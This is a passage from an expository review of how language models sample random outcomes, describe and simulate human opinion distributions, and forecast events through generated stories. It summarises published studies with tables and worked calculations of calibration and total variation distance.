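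To look for an effect of the training text, Lovering and colleagues also counted how often each number occurs in Dolma, a public collection of three trillion tokens. In base models, calibration was usually worse when one number in the problem was much more common in Dolma than the other. In several chat models the pattern reversed. They interpret this as an effect of word frequency, but small numbers are more common in text than large ones, so a large difference in frequency often goes with a lopsided ratio. A model that stays near 50/50 does worst on lopsided problems, and a model that always chooses the majority colour does best on them. These two behaviours could produce the same results without any influence from word frequency.

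### Do models copy human randomness?

People are poor at imitating chance, and psychologists have studied their errors for more than a century. Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked several models for sequences of 20 coin flips and compared them with earlier results from people. Some of the biases point in the same direction:

| | Fair coin | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences that begin with heads | 50% | about 80% | over 94% |
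| Flips that differ from the one before | 50% | about 60% | about 70% for most models at higher temperatures |

Like people, the models avoided long runs of heads or tails. Their bias was usually stronger than people's, and their next flip was easier to predict. When generating single flips, Llama 3 produced heads in all 660 at temperatures from 0 to 1.

The habit of starting with heads probably comes from human text, where the phrase is almost always "heads or tails". The models responded to wording differently from people. About 87% of people begin with heads when the instructions mention heads first, and 67% do when the instructions mention tails first. Qwen 2 7B began with heads 47% of the time when the prompt mentioned heads first and 91% when it mentioned tails first.

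Van Koevering and Kleinberg also tested whether the models had memorised particular sequences. They gave each of five models the beginnings of sequences that model had generated, and found that the continuations matched the originals about half the time, as expected by chance. Llama 3 was a partial exception, since 97% of its sequences began with heads, tails, heads, heads. Llama 3.1 divides text into the same tokens but did not show this pattern, so the difference must come from training.

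In one small experiment, models looked more random than people. Lovering and colleagues had ten volunteers and three OpenAI models play a 100-round game that required choosing heads or tails unpredictably. A standard statistical test detected no pattern in 7% of the human sequences and 19–43% of the models' sequences, compared with 98% of those from a computer. But a simple program that looked for patterns in earlier choices predicted the models' choices about as well as the people's. So whether models are more random than people depends on the task and the measure.

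Favourite numbers suggest that models both inherit human biases and exaggerate them. Seven is a well-known human favourite, and Douglas Adams's novels made 42 a popular joke answer, so it isn't surprising that a model of human text gives both numbers too high a probability. But people don't choose 7 nearly 97% of the time. The six models Jang and colleagues tested also had five different favourites between 1 and 100, which is hard to explain if they simply copied the most popular human choice from similar text.

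In the number-picking task of Lovering and colleagues, the base model and its chat version had the same favourite number in 48% of cases, about twice what chance would predict. Post-training therefore often strengthens a preference that the base model already had, but in the other 52% of cases the favourite changed.

### How well the remedies work

Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed verbalized sampling, in which the user asks a model for several replies, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and then draws one according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the reasoning behind it. Human raters prefer familiar, typical text, so post-training on their ratings makes models less varied. Asking for a distribution avoids the pull towards the single most typical reply.

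A small preference for typical text could have a large effect. Suppose the raters' bias adds α × ln(p) to the reward for a reply, where p is the probability the base model gave it. With the standard penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model, training raises the old odds between two replies to the power

1 + α / β

If α equals β, the odds are squared. A base model that began 80% of coin sequences with heads, as people do, would then begin 94% with heads. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found a similar figure, but the agreement could be a coincidence because nobody knows α for these models.

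Raters' preferences can't explain all of the loss of variety, because OLMo-2 got worse at sampling before its preference training began, and again during a stage that rewarded checkable answers.

On the Pew questions, verbalized sampling had an average TV of 0.23, not significantly different from the describing method's 0.22. Stating probabilities may add little when the aim is only variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers in one call. After 50 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o had covered 84% of the possible answers with stated probabilities and 90% without them. With another version of the prompt, the two methods were about equal.

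Xiao and colleagues adapted rejection sampling, a classical statistical method, to language models. Suppose the target is a 30% chance of 1 and a 70% chance of 0. A computer proposes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model decides whether to accept the proposal. It should accept every 0 and three sevenths, or about 43%, of the 1s. The share of 1s among the accepted numbers is then

0.43 / (0.43 + 1) = 0.30

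The model still has to make a random decision, but its errors matter less. If it accepts 53% of the 1s instead of 43%, the final share of 1s is about 35%, so an error of 10 points in the acceptance rate causes an error of about 5 points in the final share. This works because accepting every 0 requires no randomness.

In tests of 101 different probabilities, the method reduced Llama 3.1 70B's average TV from 0.20 to 0.06. Even a perfect sampler would have averaged about 0.03, because each probability was tested with only 100 samples. Part of the improvement came from the wording of the prompt. When the researchers always proposed a 1 and used the model's decision to accept or reject it as the sample, the average TV fell to 0.12. But that gain almost disappeared when they told the model to calculate the acceptance probability correctly.

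The method needs up to twice as many calls as direct sampling, and the user must know the target distribution in advance. It also needs a computer to supply the proposals, and that computer could draw the final answer itself. Xiao and colleagues agree that an ordinary random number generator is better where one is available. They see their method as useful for systems that work only in natural language, and as a way to study what models can do without tools.

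Some applications need a separate answer from each simulated person rather than a single description of the population. For these, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the personal description in the prompt. On the Pew questions, this reduced the average TV from 0.46 to 0.36. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

If a model always gives the same answer, any method that spreads out its answers might lower its TV. The researchers therefore checked whether the new variation resembled real differences between people. The simulated gaps between Democrats and Republicans correlated better with the actual gaps (0.68, up from 0.57), so the variation was not just noise. However, a simulated person's opinion now depends partly on the order of the options, and the simulated answers are still much less accurate than the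 model's own description of the distribution.

When the distribution is known, the most reliable remedy is to have the model state the probabilities and a program draw the outcome. The program can't correct the probabilities, so on the Pew questions its samples would be about as inaccurate as the model's descriptions. Putting a genuinely random number in the prompt and having the model convert it to an answer is riskier. When GPT-4o converted numbers it had generated itself, it followed the conversion rule 99.5% of the time for a fair coin but only 37.5% of the time for five equally likely options.

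All these methods are easiest to use when someone can list the possible outcomes. A program can choose between "agree" and "disagree" once it has a probability for each, but nobody can list every way a conversation might go.

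## Simulating people and scenarios

A simulation can aim to show how people would behave or how events would turn out, and the two aims call for different probabilities when the people are wrong about the events. Suppose a user asks a model to play an investor considering whether to back a new restaurant. Such investors give these restaurants a 90% chance of success, but only 60% of the restaurants succeed. To portray the investor faithfully, the model has to say "90%". If it also narrates what happens next, the restaurant should succeed in 60% of runs.

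Scoring the investor's stated confidence against the results would give an ECE of 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.33. A forecaster who always said 60% would get a Brier score of 0.24. Training the model to reduce these errors would make the investor say "60%", which would make the portrayal inaccurate.

It could also spoil the prediction of events. A real investor who feels 90% sure that a restaurant will succeed may put in all her savings, while one who feels 60% sure would probably keep some back. A simulation of how many investors go bankrupt must therefore include their overconfidence. But an investor's confidence should not change the restaurant's chance of success. If the restaurant succeeds in 90% of runs only because the investor expects it to, the simulation has copied her error into its prediction of what happens.

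A faithful portrait also includes a person's ignorance. The models that played laymen for Xu and colleagues copied the doubts but not the mistakes.

### Describing a group and answering for it

Opinion surveys are useful for testing how models portray people, because researchers know how real people answered. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested five post-trained models on three sets of questions: one from American surveys, one from international surveys, and one in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read well-known books. They prompted each model to answer as a group, such as Democrats, and in some versions also showed it the group's real answers to the five most similar questions.

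The researchers obtained each distribution of answers in three ways. They read the probabilities of the option letters, had the model write a sequence of 30 answers from the group, or asked for the percentage that would choose each option. They define the knowledge-to-simulation gap as

gap = (TV of the 30 answers / TV of the percentages) − 1

For GPT-4, this is 0.278 / 0.229 − 1, or about 21%. The results, averaged over all three sets of questions, were:

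| Model | TV, option letters | TV, 30 answers | TV, percentages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 | 21% |
| Claude Haiku | – | 0.309 | 0.254 | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 | 35% |
| Claude Opus | – | 0.325 | 0.226 | 44% |

The OpenAI models had smaller gaps on average than the Anthropic and Meta models, but a small gap doesn't mean that a model simulates people well. GPT-3.5 had the smallest gap partly because its percentages were the least accurate.

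Some of the gap is probably noise. Thirty random draws from the true distribution would already have an average TV of 0.115. If this noise is independent of the model's own errors, 30 random draws from GPT-4's percentages would have a TV of roughly

√(0.229² + 0.115²) ≈ 0.26

That alone would produce a gap of about 12%, which is more than half of GPT-4's 21% gap but only about a quarter of Claude Opus's 44%. The estimate is rough because a model can avoid some of the noise by writing a list with the right proportions, as GPT-4o did in Jang and colleagues' study.

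The way of sampling mattered more than the choice of model. Using the probabilities of the option letters in the formula, instead of the 30 answers, raises GPT-4's gap to 140%. These probabilities determine the answers a user gets by questioning simulated people one at a time. For all three models with available figures, they were worse than giving every option an equal share (TV 0.363). Adjusting the temperature reduced GPT-4's TV from 0.550 to 0.273, so its letter probabilities contained useful information about the less popular answers. The same adjustment barely helped Llama.

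GPT-4's percentages were more accurate than people's guesses. On the American surveys and the book ratings, their total variation distance from the actual distributions was 0.204, compared with 0.250 for crowd workers' estimates. Meister and colleagues don't find this very encouraging, because people are known to misjudge the opposing party's opinions, and nobody would replace a survey with people's guesses.

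The models also relied on stereotypes. When they simulated Democrats without being given real answers, they answered "very unlikely to read" 13% of the time, compared with 33% for actual Democrats, and "very likely" 25% of the time, compared with 12%. Giving them the group's answers to similar questions made this error much smaller, which suggests that the models had lacked information about the group.

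### Human behaviour beyond opinion surveys

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 models on 20 datasets of answers from people in more than 130 countries, including surveys, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles. The researchers had post-trained models output a percentage for each option, and read the base models' distributions from their token probabilities.

The score compares a model with a guess that gives every option an equal share:

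score = 100 × (1 − TV of the model / average TV of the equal guess on that dataset)

A perfect description scores 100. If guessing equal probabilities for every answer has an average total variation distance of 0.30 and the model's is 0.18, the model scores 40. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Claude's score was based on the percentages it stated, so a failure to sample cannot explain why it fell 59 points short of a perfect score. All these models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

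Claude's scores on single datasets ranged from 78 to −38. Models were best at predicting stated opinions and worse at predicting what people would choose in a gamble or a moral dilemma. They did especially badly on questions about manipulating others, belief in conspiracies and how funny people find certain jokes. Hu and colleagues suspect that post-training makes it harder for models to represent views that an assistant shouldn't hold. Claude's score fell slightly, to 39.5, when it reasoned before answering, perhaps because people often answer such questions by instinct.

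Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but lowered it on those where they were most divided. The effect changed from a gain to a loss at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 0 means that everyone agrees and 1 means that the answers are evenly split. For a question with two options, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to training that concentrates probability on a single best reply, as in the earlier examples of reward training.

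The base models' advantage on divided questions may overstate how well they predict people's answers. Suppose people split 50/50 on a question from a dataset where the equal guess has an average TV of 0.30. A base model that always stays near 50/50 scores about 100 on this question even if it has no information about people, while a post-trained model that predicts 65/35 scores 50. Cruz and colleagues found that base models tended to stay near 50% on census questions. The comparison also mixes the effect of training with that of the measurement method, because it uses token probabilities for one group of models and stated percentages for the other.

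Simulating a particular group was harder than simulating the general population. On questions selected because groups answered them differently, the average score fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice and 1.2 points for those defined by gender. Simulation scores correlated strongly with scores on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning (r = 0.94). The correlation is based on only eight models, but it is consistent with the view that many of the errors come from missing knowledge.

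### When simulated people interact

A model may predict separate answers well and still get the result wrong when people respond to each other. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adapts 30 classic social experiments to test this. Each experiment compares two or more conditions that differ in one factor, such as a penalty or the information participants receive. In one version, the model reads a description and predicts whether the factor will raise or lower the outcome. In the other, it plays the participants, who see only what their position allows, and the researchers measure the outcome under each condition.

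The net directional score is the share of results in the same direction as the human study minus the share in the opposite direction. GLM-5.3 did best in both versions:

| Task for GLM-5.3 | Same direction | No effect | Opposite direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the effect | 92.0% | 0.7% | 7.3% | 0.847 |
| Simulate the participants | 66.0% | 13.3% | 20.7% | 0.453 |

All eight models in the study scored 0.37 to 0.51 higher at predicting effects than at reproducing them. The score doesn't account for the size of an effect, so even a tiny simulated difference counts as a success if it has the right sign.

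Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to errors that build up between a person's beliefs and the group's behaviour, which they call a bias cascade. One error can occur when beliefs turn into actions. Suppose a new rule raises the share of people who think cooperation pays from 25% to 75%. If people cooperate only when they think it pays, the cooperation rate rises by 50 points. Simulated people with the same beliefs might cooperate every time because post-training encourages friendliness. The rate would be 100% under both rules, and the effect would disappear.

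A simulation can also get wrong how people react to each other. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1 at random and win if their choices match in the next round. The first player always repeats her choice. If the second player can see it, a human copies it, but a simulated player does the opposite. Each player still chooses 1 half the time, so checking individual choices would not reveal the error. But seeing the choice raises the success rate from 50% to 100% for humans and lowers it from 50% to 0% for simulated players.

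These examples show that the errors can occur, but not that they caused GLM's low score. As evidence, the researchers show that models reproduced fewer effects when more steps separated the factor from the outcome, and only where the model had predicted the effect correctly. But experiments with many steps may be harder for other reasons, and 30 tasks are too few to separate these reasons. Adding GLM's own prediction to its prompt raised its simulation score only to 0.520, a change that could be due to chance.

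Memory could explain part of the gap. The human studies are well known, so a model may predict a result because it has read about it. Having read about it would help much less when the model plays a participant who knows nothing of the study. If a classic finding was wrong, a model that remembered it would score higher against the published result than an accurate simulation would.

The simulation score also depended on wording. Five paraphrases of the instruction that sets up the roles produced scores from 0.220 to 0.593, a range almost as large as GLM's gap of 0.393. The true size of the gap is therefore uncertain. With the best wording it would have been about 0.25, and predictions would still have been more accurate than simulations.

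Errors in a simulation can cancel out as well as build up. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that simulated groups in repeated social dilemmas could reproduce the overall level of cooperation even though the individual agents did not behave like real people. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that the individuals are simulated accurately, and the total may no longer be correct if the rules change.

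Simulations in which agents exchange probabilities may also give different results depending on whether the agents are asked if a claim is true or if it is false. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) studied agents that report how likely a claim is, with each report influencing the agent's neighbours in later rounds. Three small open models failed to keep the probabilities of "true" and "false" consistent. If an agent gives a claim 60% and its opposite 50%, the second answer implies that the claim is only 50% likely, and the agents then pass that difference on to each other.

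### Counting how stories end

A user could also estimate a probability by writing the opening of a story about a situation, having a model continue it many times and counting the endings. If the story is about a restaurant, and the restaurant succeeds in 60 of 100 continuations, the estimated chance of success is 60%. This method seems well suited to base models, because they only have to continue text, not give a number.

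The method gives accurate probabilities only if the details in the story are representative of the cases the user wants to predict, and each ending is about as common in the training stories as in life.

Details can mislead even when every individual continuation is realistic. Suppose half of new restaurants have an experienced owner, and that 80% of those succeed, compared with 40% of the rest. Overall, 60% succeed. If the opening mentions an experienced owner, the count will be near 80%, which answers a different question. Leaving the owner's experience open doesn't solve the problem if the model itself chooses an experienced owner in 90% of stories. The count would then be

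0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%

Post-trained models are particularly prone to this, since they often make the same choice on nearly every run.

The second condition fails when people write about some endings more than others. The odds of success in stories are

real odds × (share of successes that people write about / share of failures that people write about)

The restaurant's real odds of success are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If people write about 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, the odds in the text are 4.5, and a model that matches the text perfectly makes the restaurant succeed in 82% of its stories. The error can also go the other way. Newspapers report plane crashes much more often than safe landings, so stories that open on an aircraft may end badly far too often. Such a model is calibrated to the text but not to real outcomes, and more runs would only measure the wrong probability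 more precisely.

Stories about the future are harder to simulate because a model has never read text written after its training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports anecdotes in which GPT-3.5 wrote about the future from the standpoint of someone in the present, and suggests, with little confidence, that the model treated text about the future as fiction. If so, its stories would end more like novels than like real events.

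### Simulated patients

Medical records come much closer to meeting both conditions, because hospitals keep them whether or not a patient's story is interesting. Researchers have trained models to predict the next event in a patient's record, much as a language model predicts the next token. The model simulates many possible futures for a patient, and the share that contain a heart attack, for example, serves as an estimate of the patient's risk of having one.

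Counting how simulations end can give well-calibrated probabilities when the training data contain outcomes in realistic proportions. In *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026), the ratio of observed to predicted events was close to 1 for all the selected medical events, without any later correction.

Training on real data is not enough to make simulations accurate, though. The model in *FlatASCEND* (2026) also learned from real records, but it produced too few long gaps between events. The average gap was 7.2 days in its simulations and 15.6 days in the real data, and its histories covered a median of 10 days instead of 154. Counting how many of the simulated patients fell ill within six months would give far too low a number, because most of their histories end before then.

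Small errors can also grow as a simulation gets longer, because the model uses its own earlier output as if it were real data. In *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026), the total variation distance between simulated and real event frequencies rose by about 0.04 each time the history doubled in length, even after a correction, which adds up to about 0.30 from 1 to 256 events.

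*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) proposes a test for one source of such drift. A model's prediction should not change on average when it adds its own simulated cases to the prompt, since these contain no new information. Suppose a model gives the next customer a 60% chance of buying. It simulates one customer, then raises the chance to 65% if that customer bought and leaves it at 60% otherwise. The new average is

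0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 60% = 63%

The prediction has risen by three points without any evidence, and it may rise further with every customer. To stay consistent, the model would have to lower the chance to 52.5% after a customer who didn't buy.

The number of runs limits precision too. With 100 runs and a true probability of 60%, the standard error is about 5 points. An event with a 1% chance per run will not occur in 37% of such sets of runs. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) points out that patients with very different risks of a rare outcome can therefore get the same score, and proposes estimators that give continuous risk scores instead of counts.

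### Forecasts told as stories

Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, tested stories as forecasts. Despite the title, they used the post-trained chatbots ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, whose training data officially ended in September 2021. In spring 2023, their assistants asked who would win the main Academy Awards of March 2022. One prompt listed the nominees and asked for the likeliest winner. Another asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Each prompt ran 100 times, and ChatGPT-4 named the actual winner in these shares of its replies:

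| Award | Winner | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best supporting actor | Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% |
| Best actor | Will Smith | 19% | 97% |
| Best supporting actress | Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% |
| Best actress | Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% |
| Best picture | *CODA* | 2% | 18% |

The stories did much better, but much of the advantage came from avoiding refusals. For best actor, ChatGPT-4 gave a single name in only about 26 of 100 replies to the direct question, and 19 of those (73%) named Smith. Best actress is stronger evidence that the stories helped. Among the direct replies that chose one nominee, about 22% named Chastain and 44% named Kristen Stewart. In the stories, 42% named Chastain and 24% named Stewart.

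These shares are weak evidence about calibration, since 100 runs on one award are still only one event. Treating them as probabilities is also risky. In ChatGPT-3.5's stories, the favourites for the four acting awards won 83%, 80%, 69% and 73% of the time, an average of 76%, but only two of the four actually won. With so few awards, this difference could be due to chance.

ChatGPT-4's near-certainty is also suspicious, because little that people knew in September 2021 could have justified giving Kotsur a 100% chance. A post-trained model may choose one nominee every time without good grounds, but that wouldn't explain why it chose correctly. Information from after the official cutoff could explain both the consistency and the correct choice, and commenters had suspected such leaks in dynomight's test of GPT-4. Pham and Cunningham argue against a leak because accuracy rose when they repeated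 the tests in May 2024 on versions trained on later data. That shows the earlier versions had less information about 2022, but they could still have had some.

Their inflation test distinguishes what happened from what people expected. Both chatbots refused every direct request for a forecast, so the researchers asked for a speech set in October 2022 in which Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, lists the inflation rate for each of the previous twelve months. For every month, ChatGPT-4's numbers included the rate the public had expected, according to a University of Michigan survey. For eight of the months, the actual rate was an outlier among those numbers.

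Powell's speeches were therefore closer to what the public expected than to what happened. The model may have learned those expectations from text, or it may have extended past inflation into the future as the public did. Its uncertainty was also unrealistic, because a good forecaster would have been surer about the first month than about the eleventh. For October 2021, only a month after the cutoff, most of the model's numbers lay between 2.5% and 6.25%, about as wide a spread as for most later months.

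The choice of speaker also changed the forecast. An unnamed economics professor gave less accurate inflation figures than Powell did, although both stories described the same economy. A count of such speeches combines the model's forecast of inflation with its prediction of what the speaker would say. A story that only narrates events would avoid some of the speaker's influence, but it would still depend on which events writers choose to tell.

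No published study seems to directly compare how often events occur in a general language model's stories, the probabilities the model gives when asked about the same events, and the real outcomes. *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?* (2024) covers part of this comparison by forecasting how unfinished conversations will end. It takes forecasts either from the model's answer to a yes-or-no question or from a stated probability. Having the model finish each conversation many times would supply the missing frequency. The full comparison would need hundreds of events from after the training cutoff, and ideally a base model, whose stories would probably vary more.

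A test of calibration would also need data on outcomes, not just word counts. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that the verbalized sampling paper compared stated probabilities with how often each answer, such as the name of a state, occurs in a body of text. A good match would show only that the probabilities are calibrated to that text.

The closest available comparison with outcomes comes from games. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), an agent tried out plans in a language model's simulation of a game, and the researchers ran the same plans in the real game engine. Plans looked more successful in the simulation when the model had to predict the other players' actions. Giving the agent more plans to choose from raised the predicted gain but not the actual one. Choosing the plan with the highest estimate would cause some of this gap even if the simulation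 were not optimistic in general. If ten plans each have a 50% chance of success and the simulation's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest estimate will average about 65%.

### Missing knowledge, failed expression or a correct portrait

A simulated investor who is overconfident may be a correct portrait of overconfident people, while one who seems sensible may be a mistake. Four measurements are needed to tell: what real investors say, what simulated investors say, what the model states when asked to describe real investors, and how often the ventures succeed. In the restaurant example, these could be:

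| Diagnosis | Real investors | Simulated investors | Model's description of investors | Restaurants that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct portrait of a bias | 90% | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Failure to express | 90% | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| Missing distribution | 90% | 70% | 70% | 60% |

Comparing simulated investors only with the restaurants' outcomes would make the wrong simulation look better. Simulated investors who say 70% are off by 10 points, so they appear better calibrated than the simulation that matches real investors, which is off by 30. Comparing both with real investors shows which one is accurate. If a simulation fails that comparison, the model's description shows whether it could have done better.

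The comparison has to cover the whole distribution. If half of real investors say 100% and half say 80%, a simulation in which everyone says 90% has the right average but a total variation distance of 1, the maximum. The story's events also need a separate check, because a model can portray investors perfectly and still generate stories in which their restaurants succeed too often.

By this test, GPT-4's results on opinions contain two kinds of error. Its option letters had a TV of 0.550, while the percentages it stated had a TV of 0.229, so most of the error in the letters came from failing to express a distribution it could describe. The remaining 0.229 is an error in the description. The low scores in *SIMBENCH* are also for descriptions, at least for post-trained models, so they point to missing or distorted knowledge.

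A model that gives a wrong description may still have the relevant knowledge, since a probe can find information that the model fails to report. Meister and colleagues improved the models' answers by showing them real answers to similar questions, which may have supplied new facts or helped the models use what they had already learned. A correct description may be memorized, a risk that researchers can reduce by using unpublished surveys.

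The same test explains why the simulated Powell speeches are hard to classify. The survey measured what the public expected, but the prompt asked for a speech by the head of the central bank about past rates he already knew. An accurate simulation of Powell would have given the actual figures. The simulated figures were therefore wrong for Powell, though they were close to what the public expected.
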